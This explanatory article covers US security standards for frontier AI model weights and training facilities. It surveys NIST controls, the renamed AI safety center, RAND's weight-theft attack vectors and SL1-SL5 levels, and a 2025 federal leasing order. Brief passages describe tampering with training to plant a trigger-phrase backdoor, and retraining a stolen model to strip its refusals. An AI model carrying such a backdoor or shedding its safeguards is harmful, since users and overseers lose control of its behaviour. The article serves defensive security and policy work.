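# Security standards for AI model weights and frontier training facilities under NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

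## What has to be protected, and what a NIST standard is

Security standards for AI model weights are rules and guidelines for protecting the most capable AI models, and the data centers that train them, from theft, sabotage and shutdown. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and a small AI center inside it are mainly responsible for writing them. The center has had three names since 2023. A presidential order of January 2025 made such security a condition of building frontier AI data centers on federal land, meaning data centers able to train a model that roughly matches or exceeds the state of the art. The order lasted only months, and NIST published its first draft on AI data center security in July 2026.

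### Weights and checkpoints

A large AI model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for any given input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialized chips, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who copies the finished weights and knows the fixed arithmetic that uses them can run the model.

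Running a model takes far less computation than training it. Engineers estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and that running the finished model takes about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. A model with N weights and D training tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations to train and 2N operations per token to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3D, so a thief would have to run about 3D tokens through the stolen model before using as much computation as its developer used to train it.

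Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives a sense of scale, because Meta released its weights in 2024 and described the training. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It would have to generate about 47 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did, so a 1,000-token answer takes about one 47-billionth of the training computation. Meta trained the model on up to about 16,000 chips, but a compressed version runs on a single server with eight. At two bytes per weight, the full model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief also avoids the cost of salaries, data collection and failed experiments, but would still need many chips to serve the model to millions of people or run thousands of copies as a workforce.

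Long training runs break down often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch of Llama's training, most of them from hardware faults. To avoid starting over, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the training state. That state includes running averages for each weight, so a checkpoint can be several times the size of the weights alone. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for a long run and a portable copy of the model. A thief who takes a late checkpoint gets a nearly finished model and the training state needed to continue training it.

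Developers cannot undo a theft of model weights, because stolen weights keep working without any contact with their owner and no one can show that every copy has been deleted. Account bans, usage monitoring and filters on dangerous requests all run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Refusals trained into the model remain in the copy, but further training can remove them, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI from hostile states, considers this loss of safeguards much more damaging than the loss of intellectual property. The only remedy is to wait for newer models to overtake the stolen one.

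Training facilities hold secret training methods as well as weights. Thiergart considers the methods even harder to guard, since a valuable one may be only a couple of lines of code.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Federal law defines information security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The theft of model weights is a failure of confidentiality because someone with no right to the weights has obtained them.

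Integrity means that nobody improperly alters the information or the system. An intruder who tampers with training data or a checkpoint could leave the developer with a weaker model, or with one that misbehaves when given a particular phrase. Such an attack removes no data, so a defense that monitors only outgoing traffic will miss it. Thiergart argued that sabotage would remain a danger even if China caught up and had less reason to steal. In this argument, once AI systems do much of AI research, progress could accelerate so fast that a developer set back at the wrong moment never regains its place. Thiergart guessed that the setback would have to last anywhere from days to months.

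Availability means the system works when its owners need it. Someone who shuts off the cooling can halt a training cluster without reading or changing any data. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day.

These aims conflict in practice. Frequent checkpoints protect availability but create more copies of the weights that a thief might find. Disconnecting a suspicious server may save the weights but will probably stop the training run. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the cost of lost computing time among the factors that complicate any response to an intrusion.

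### Inside a training facility

Most of the floor holds racks of accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for training. A frontier model is too big for any one chip, so software splits the weights across many. During training, the weights are normally unencrypted in the chips' memory because the chips have to calculate with them.

The accelerators constantly exchange partial results over a dedicated high-speed network called the fabric. Security staff in an ordinary data center put much of their effort into the boundary where traffic enters and leaves, but in a training cluster an enormous volume of traffic moves between machines inside that boundary. Separate storage systems supply the training data and receive the checkpoints, so complete copies of the model accumulate there.

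Management systems run all this. A scheduler decides which machines work on which job. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small extra computer that lets technicians remotely restart the machine or replace its firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), even while the main processor is off. An attacker who gets into the management network may therefore be able to spread from one server to the whole cluster. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* gives this danger particular weight.

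Researchers log in to the cluster from offices that may be in another state, technicians swap failed parts by hand, and suppliers' engineers come to service their own equipment. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were still stored outside the cluster, on researchers' laptops and other hardware, and expected companies to scale that back.

Power and cooling systems also need protection. A large site can draw hundreds of megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat. Industrial controllers operate the switchgear, pumps and chillers. The accelerators cannot run for long without these controllers, even though the controllers hold no model weights.

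### Controls, baselines and overlays

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and measurement is still its core work. It does not regulate companies and cannot fine them for poor security. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and prescribes national standards.

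NIST does have an elaborate system for describing security. Its main catalog, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, holds more than a thousand entries in twenty families. Each entry states a single requirement and is either a control or an enhancement to one. For example, control SC-28 requires an organization to protect information "at rest", meaning in storage, and leaves a blank for the organization to specify which information.

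Agencies apply only part of the catalog to any one system. They rate separately how much harm a failure of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. Limited harm is low impact, serious harm is moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm is high. The highest of the three ratings determines the system's baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for that impact level. The low baseline has about 150 entries and the high one about 370. SC-28 is in the moderate and high baselines, along with an enhancement that calls for encryption, but not in the low one.

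Baselines suit general-purpose systems. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system by adding, removing or changing controls. An overlay for training clusters could fill the blank in SC-28 with "model weights and checkpoints". It could also add dual authorization, an enhancement that is in the catalog but not in any baseline, so that copying a full set of weights would require two people's approval. Where a control relies on inspection equipment too slow for an accelerator fabric, the overlay could substitute a workable alternative.

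### How a guideline becomes binding

People speak loosely of "NIST standards", but most of these documents are guidelines, and SP 800-53 is one. Federal agencies must follow it all the same. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act obliges them to meet the compulsory standards that NIST writes and the Commerce Secretary approves, and one of those standards, from 2006, requires them to use the controls in SP 800-53. (Military and intelligence systems come under a separate committee, which draws on the same catalog.)

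A private company has no duty to follow NIST standards unless another legal instrument, usually a contract, creates one. The Defense Department requires suppliers that handle its sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from its main catalog, and a supplier that does not comply can lose the work. A lease can impose similar requirements on a company that builds on government land, and an export license for advanced chips can set security conditions for the data center that receives them. A statute can bind companies that seek no contract, lease, or license from the government, or it can reward compliance instead. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a legal defense in data-breach suits if their security program conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's.

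A company that trains a model in its own building, with private money and for private customers, does not have to follow SP 800-53 unless a law or an agreement requires it to. Much of the policy argument since 2025 has been about which of these instruments to use.

### Three names for one center

The center meant to apply this system to AI began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). It was founded within NIST in 2023 and reached agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to *US AI Safety Institute* on the EA Crux Project's online wiki. PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's purpose under President Biden as understanding and defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them.

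The Trump administration at first planned to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name. On May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a draft announcement under that name, with largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The center stayed within NIST and became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). Lutnick had already signaled this approach at an awards ceremony in May, where he said "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even so, the list of the center's tasks from SSTI,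 an organization that follows innovation policy, began with guidelines for the security of AI systems and help for industry in developing voluntary standards.

The third name came from a change in vocabulary. On September 22, 2026, Trump called for official documents to say "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaces "AI" with "SI" in the executive branch's websites, reports and policy documents. The order's definition, quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so an "SI system" in a recent NIST document is an AI system and need not be superhuman at anything. The order also gave the president's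 science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

NIST's old AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was edited on September 30, the day after the order was signed. The center was still called CAISI on July 21, when Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that its head had changed. By October 12, Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but the order very probably prompted it, which would place it in the two weeks after September 29.

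The stated mission has hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists security guidelines and voluntary standards first, followed by voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the division responsible for SP 800-53, as a partner in standards work, while the current one names only "NIST staff".

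The center's position in government has changed more than its tasks have. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cyber directors. ABC News reported in November that former officials described an informal reporting line of that kind, and that critics feared it would soften the center's findings to suit the industry. The same story said the center had stopped publishing its research, but it still issues drafts. NIST lists one from CAISSI, on evaluating how far AI systems add to what people can do, that is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the director of NIST has also been its acting head since July.

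## 2024: RAND's study of how weights could be stolen and its five security levels

A standard for protecting model weights has to start with who might steal them and how. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published the first systematic study of this in May 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) listed 38 attack methods, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. AI companies have since referred to the levels in their security policies, and a 2026 draft standard is meant to define SL5 in detail.

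RAND's study covers only the theft of weights, whether by copying or by imitation. It excludes sabotage, shutdown, and the theft of training data and source code. RAND started with weights because they hold the result of everything else a developer pays for and are comparatively easy to guard. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, and few people ever need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the lead author estimated that stealing the weights would save a thief hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

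### Evidence from 32 experts

Much of the evidence came from interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had worked at such companies. The others were six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry and two experts on insider threats.

The authors also searched the public record for real attacks. They listed an attack if they found a case of it, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret. They included a few others, several of them specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely.

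The same experts estimated what each kind of attacker could do. They gave scores, then argued over the provisional results in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is the authors' judgment of the experts' central view.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

An attack vector is a route that brings an attacker closer to the weights. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. The cases below are some of those RAND collected.

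| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploits software flaws, from ones the owner forgot to patch to ones the maker doesn't know about | Attackers used four unknown flaws to spy on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks people out of passwords, guesses them, or uses one login to reach the next | A hacker got into Uber in 2022 by deceiving an employee |
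| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks or secretly weakens the encryption and login systems | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and weakened its products |
| Bypassing security | 3 | Finds a misconfigured server, a forgotten copy or a weaker entrance | Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 |
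| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or queries a model in order to reconstruct or imitate it | Attackers compromised a component of the AI software PyTorch in December 2022 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches a network with no outside connection, taps lines, or reads secrets from sound or radio emissions | Researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment |
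| Physical access | 7 | Plants devices, steals laptops, defeats locks or storms the building | Attackers posing as janitors installed keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank in London |
| Supply chain | 3 | Corrupts the products, code or vendors that the target relies on | Thieves got into the retailer Target's network through its heating and cooling contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, threatens or plants employees, or gains a hold over the company itself | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 and accused them of selling military information to China |

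A company usually has to defend against all of these routes, because one open route can be enough. Strong encryption does not help much if an administrator with the key takes a bribe. RAND also pointed out that weights had already escaped. It counted a Meta model that leaked online in 2023 as a certain case, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024 as an arguable one.

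### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers by "operational capacity", meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
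| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The budgets understate what states can do because they cover only a single operation. A state has usually already paid for its hacking tools, spies and cable taps, and can reuse them at little extra cost.

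Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs because stopping either takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and skill than a gang, but they start with access that a gang would have to gain.

### Which attacker could do what

The scores run from 1 to 5, and each covers a range of 20 percentage points. A 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. An operation counts as a success if it makes real progress toward stealing the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them.

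| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting unpatched software | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using many unknown flaws at once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrupting machine-learning software at its source | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
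| Reading emissions and other side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Seizing the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the 38 attack vectors scores a 5 for OC1 or OC2. Two do for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5. The report gives inconsistent counts of the attacks that are beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states: about a dozen in the summary, eight in a later chapter and nine in the table.

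A low score can understate the risk because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 88 percent. However, the scores assume a target with only ordinary security, and a well-defended company should do better.

The experts mostly agreed about hobbyists and criminals but disagreed much more about states, especially about side channels and how many unknown software flaws a state can use. Nearly all considered insiders a serious risk.

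### The five levels and a bribed engineer

Each level should stop the class of attacker with the same number, from OC1 at SL1 to OC5 at SL5. The researchers placed each protective measure by finding the weakest class of attacker with a better than 20 percent chance of carrying out the attack that the measure counters. They then adjusted the lists with the experts. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

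RAND gave rough timelines of about a year for most of the steps it considered urgent and perhaps five years for defenses against the most capable states. It did not give a separate timeline for each level.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a foreign intelligence service hides its identity and pays an engineer to copy the weights of a model the engineer works on. RAND warned that recruiters can adapt their story to the target, so an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive may hear from someone who seems to want more openness.

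SL1 should keep out amateurs. A company can meet much of this level by renting space from a large cloud provider with guarded data centers. It also encrypts the weights, gives access only to the groups of employees who need it, and logs who opens them. Staff log in with a second factor, such as a code sent by text message, and the company installs most software updates within two weeks. The security team may be one person. The experts thought many organizations already did much of this in 2024. None of it hinders the engineer, whom the company simply trusts to keep sensitive files on its systems. The log would record the copying, but perhaps nobody would read it until the weights were gone.

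At SL2 the opponent is a professional looking for an easy target, and most of the measures are standard good practice applied without gaps. The company keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, and either blocks copies that break the rules or searches its network for them. Employees who touch the weights log in with a physical security key, and the system records their actions in a log no one can edit. An outside firm tries to break in, and qualified staff are on call day and night. Here too, much of the work was already under way in the industry.

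The engineer now has to break explicit rules and leaves a trail, but the whole development team may still have access to the weights. RAND deliberately left insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

SL3 is the first level meant to stop the engineer, along with organized criminals. Its main idea is that even people who work with the weights should not be able to copy them freely. RAND offered three ways to do this. Researchers can use a few reviewed functions that run or adjust the model without revealing its weights. They can run any code they like on a server that releases very little data, or work freely on computers with no outside connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

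The restricted server protects the weights by limiting how much data can leave it each hour. RAND suggested 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. The full weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, or about 203 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, and RAND assumed that a thief would settle for a compressed copy of that kind. At the example limit, the engineer would need about 58 years to copy the compressed weights off the server.

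RAND's other example sets a much looser limit. If each of 50 researchers may take out one gigabyte a month, one of them would need about 17 years to remove the compressed Llama, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only four months. RAND's suggested cap on the total taken out, less than 1 percent of the weights per year, therefore has to apply as well as the individual quotas.

SL3 also reduces the number of people with access. At most 100 may run their own code on the restricted server, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. A full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Employees with access are screened every six months, and their colleagues learn how to report suspicious behavior. RAND cited a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking secrets. In almost 40 percent of those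 cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

The security team at this level has at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is more. It maintains two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The engineer would now need accomplices or a lot of time to steal the weights.

Most of the steps RAND called urgent belong to SL3, such as authorizing fewer people to access the weights, making interfaces safer and setting up a program against insider threats. RAND thought most of the urgent steps were feasible within about a year, so a company that made security a priority in mid-2024 could probably have come close to SL3 by mid-2025.

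SL4 should stop the routine operations of major intelligence agencies. The company keeps the weights in a physically separate area and no longer relies on software alone to protect them. Cables or other hardware limit how much data can leave, to roughly 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. Such limits can be impractical, and the experts argued heatedly over them. RAND allows the protected area to be a single server or a whole data center. For Llama, 5 percent comes to about 40 gigabytes a year, or about 320 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for a single server but not for a data center with millions of users.

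Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly favored it, but in mid-2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical tampering.

Staff with direct access to the weights go through a reliability program like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. Phones are banned near the machines, and any change to the code that handles the weights waits at least 24 hours so that several people can see it and object. Even two people together can't reach the machines without further approval. The intelligence service would have to recruit at least three people or combine bribery with a technical attack. SL4 also calls for a security team of about 100 people and four independent layers of defense against technical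 attacks. RAND gave no date for SL4, but it listed hardware limits on outgoing data among the projects that might take five years.

SL5 concerns the few operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND defined it more cautiously than the lower levels, whose systems "can likely thwart" the attacker, saying only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. Training and much of the research take place on an isolated network. Several people have to approve any data that leaves it, and the total must stay below 50 gigabytes a month.

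To serve customers, the company would keep the weights in sealed devices modeled on hardware security modules, which hold secret keys and use them without revealing them. RAND knew of no such device for AI models. It also called for armed guards, weekly equipment inspections, eight independent layers of defense, and protection equal to that for the most sensitive classified intelligence.

At SL5, an engineer is never alone with the system and could not remove the model without recruiting several colleagues. A state that cannot bribe employees may threaten them instead, so executives and staff with access get physical protection and help from counterintelligence specialists. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

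### Benchmarks, not a standard

RAND's lists are preliminary benchmarks that a security team can compare with its own system. RAND described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expected to correct them over time. Companies can meet the same goal by other means, and the levels do not specify which one a given model needs.

An auditor would struggle to certify anyone against RAND's security levels. Many of the figures are only examples, and RAND said more research was needed to set the 5 percent limit at SL4. RAND referred to existing standards in its lists, such as NIST's SP 800-171 at SL3, but did not ask for certification. A standards body would also have to fix at least one mistake. For the sealed device at SL5, RAND asked for Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic hardware that has only four levels.

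A more serious gap is that RAND scored attackers only against a company at SL1, not at higher levels. The claim that SL4 would probably stop an intelligence agency therefore rests on expert opinion about a list of measures, with no estimate of how much each measure lowers an attacker's chances of success.

### Would fixed levels make companies secure?

Critics of fixed levels worry that companies will focus on enforcing a policy instead of on being secure. Some of the SL5 wording supports this worry, such as the "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network". A completely isolated network should have no external connections, and a company could meet this requirement while leaving a way in.

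Nevo and colleagues acknowledged that a prescriptive framework can distract an organization from its particular needs, but they argued that flexible frameworks fail too. When each company defines its own requirements, companies end up with very different ideas of what counts as secure. That may be acceptable if only their own money is at stake, but a stolen frontier model could harm everyone else.

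The levels also have some protection against companies treating them as a checklist. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop, and the measures listed are only a suggested way to do that. From SL3 up, an elite outside team attacks the system using employee credentials and full knowledge of its design, and RAND counts the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole. At SL4, the company also runs software inside the protected area that constantly tries to get data out.

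This answer is good for SL3 but weaker for SL5, because a company can hire people who attack as well as a criminal gang does, but not 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars and secret methods. At SL5 it has to rely on the list, and the critics' worry is strongest there.

In a separate study, RAND looked at how regulators enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that, in addition to good requirements, a working system needs a capable institution in charge, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement.

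### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

Some of the experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever significantly hinder a state's top-priority operation.

Past breaches support the pessimists. Intruders or leakers have exposed secrets of the National Security Agency and the CIA, both of which take security very seriously. The people behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB drive. They also attacked five of the plant's suppliers. RAND's table gives OC5 attackers a score of 4 even against an isolated network, meaning a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting in, although that score is for an otherwise ordinary company.

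RAND thought it infeasible in 2024 to defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states, but expected that new hardware and isolated networks could change this. Its best precedent is the master keys that secure web traffic depends on, which the organizations responsible for them keep in hardware security modules. Weights are harder to protect this way because they are far larger and thousands of chips have to work with them at once.

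RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later described a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. The design divides the system with strict partitions, uses links that carry data in only one direction, and checks the most critical parts with mathematical proofs. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software. The design makes SL5 more credible for running a finished model, but it does not cover training, where researchers need to make constant changes.

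Public evidence cannot settle the dispute. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and states have little reason to announce failed attacks. The pessimists are probably right that no defense is certain to work. But even the leading states can run only a few top-priority operations at a time, so a defense that forces them to use one of these operations has some value. Delaying a theft also helps more with weights than with many other secrets, because newer models surpass the stolen one.

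### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

The 2024 study left out the methods that developers use to build their models. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These can include new ways to train a model, improve it after training, or run it more efficiently.

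Such methods are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. A thief who takes weights can use one model at once, while one who takes a training method can apply it to every model they later train, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. The authors gave the example of training on human ratings of a model's answers, now a standard technique. An outsider who had learned of it before publication could have used it to improve each of their later models.

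RAND had less evidence to draw on than in 2024. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely, and RAND added follow-up interviews and a targeted literature search. It identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defined five cumulative "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

The main difficulty is that a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training method may exist at once in code, internal documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works on it. A thief may need only one of these. Many insights also take up very little data. At SL3's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out a two-page description of about 4 kilobytes would take 36 seconds, compared with 58 years for the compressed Llama. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the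 transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method by observing how a product behaves.

In 2024, the experts gave amateurs little chance of bribing an employee to help steal weights. But the 2026 participants rated human and organizational weaknesses as highly exploitable by attackers of every class, because an employee can give away an idea without meaning to.

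A bribed engineer is also harder to stop here. Output limits, sealed devices and guarded rooms make it difficult to take out a large file, but an engineer who understands the method can explain it to the buyer. The main defense is compartmentalization, which means each person learns only the part they need.

ISL1 and ISL2 are largely ordinary good practice that many frontier developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a program against insider threats and separate network segments, and the authors thought a company could adopt it and remain recognizable. At ISL4 and ISL5, developers would need isolated facilities shielded against stray emissions, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Developers may be unable to do some of this without government help. A company can choose different levels for its weights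 and its methods; the authors' example is ISL4 for weights and only ISL2 for methods.

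## January 2025: the order that made security a condition of building on federal land

RAND offered its security levels as advice. Until January 2025, the federal government wanted to know how companies guarded their weights but did not require any particular level of protection.

The duty to report dates from October 2023. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined these as broadly trained models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Each company was to report who owned and held the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how it kept intruders from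 tampering with training.

Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the 6ND estimate, so Meta would not have had to report on it. The order set no minimum for the protective measures, so a company that left its weights on a badly secured server could have complied by reporting that it did so.

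The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, followed a year later. It stated that foreign states almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI work, and that they had previously used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. It also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities. The term covers weights and, in some cases, training data and code.

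NSM-25 assigned most of the resulting work to the government. Intelligence officials had to look for weak points in the AI supply chain, and the committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to critical technical artifacts. The memorandum made AISI the main contact for voluntary testing and listed five topics on which it should advise developers, but protecting weights from theft was not among them.

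### The leasing scheme

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. Most of the order concerns land, electricity and permits. The Departments of Defense and Energy would each find at least three sites on their own land, if possible, and lease them to companies that would build and own frontier AI data centers there. Each company would pay all the costs, including a market rent, and would have to secure enough new clean power to match its consumption hour by hour. In return, it would get faster permits and federal help connecting to the grid.

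| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The two departments identify sites |
| March 31, 2025 | They invite bids, which close within 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | They announce winners and finish the framework for leases |
| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to issue all permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| January 14, 2026 | The Defense Department issues rules on protecting computing hardware |
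| December 31, 2027 | Target for operating at full capacity |

The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), called this timeline ambitious for projects that often take years to permit. The firm also thought Biden and the incoming Trump administration might find common ground on data centers. Trump revoked the order that July, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

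Bidders had to describe the training they planned to do at the site and submit a plan of "proposed lab-security measures", including rules on which people and materials could enter. The departments would consider each bidder's security measures, and its ability to carry them out, as one of 16 criteria, which also included financing, energy efficiency and labor standards. The order set no minimum score for security and no weight for any criterion, so a well-financed bidder with mediocre security could still have won.

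Bidders would also have had to write their security plans without knowing which standards the lease would impose. Bidding would close by the end of April, but the order gave no date for naming the standards. The departments would have needed them by June 30, when the lease framework was due.

### Three definitions

The order defined a "frontier AI data center" as one that could produce, within a reasonable time, a model that approximately matches the state of the art in either performance or the computation used to train it. The definition depended on what the facility could do, so a company could not avoid it by using a huge cluster only to serve customers.

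Executive Order 14110 used a fixed number of operations as its threshold. The 2025 definition compares a model with the best of its time, so it does not go out of date as training runs grow. However, a data center that qualifies on opening day may stop qualifying once competitors build much larger ones. The 2025 order does not define "reasonable" or "approximately", so a lease would have had to define them.

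The order defines a "model weight" in the same words as the 2023 order. In 2024, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, interpreted those words to include weights from intermediate checkpoints and from fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. The definition does not cover the rest of the training state in a checkpoint or the methods used to train the model.

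The order defines "lab-security measures" as steps against threats to a data center's operation, threats to the integrity of what it stores, and unauthorized access. These correspond to availability, integrity and confidentiality, so the term covers more than theft. It appears only in the rules for bidders, and the security requirement in the lease is worded differently.

### What section 4(h)(iv) required

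Section 4(h) lists ten terms that the Defense and Energy secretaries had to include in their leases or contracts. The fourth "require[s] adherence to technical standards and guidelines" for cyber, supply-chain and physical security.

The order bound only officials, so a company would take on the duty only by signing a lease. The secretaries had some room to soften the term, since they had to include it only as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed. Someone who thought a lease too weak could not have relied on the order to sue the government, because under section 11(c) the order creates no enforceable rights.

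The order allowed one company to own a data center's buildings, another to run them and a third to train models there. The security term did not specify which of them had to meet the standards. If only the owner signed the lease, a developer renting the chips would not have agreed to meet them. To bind the developer, the lease would have had to require the owner to pass the duty on to its tenants and contractors.

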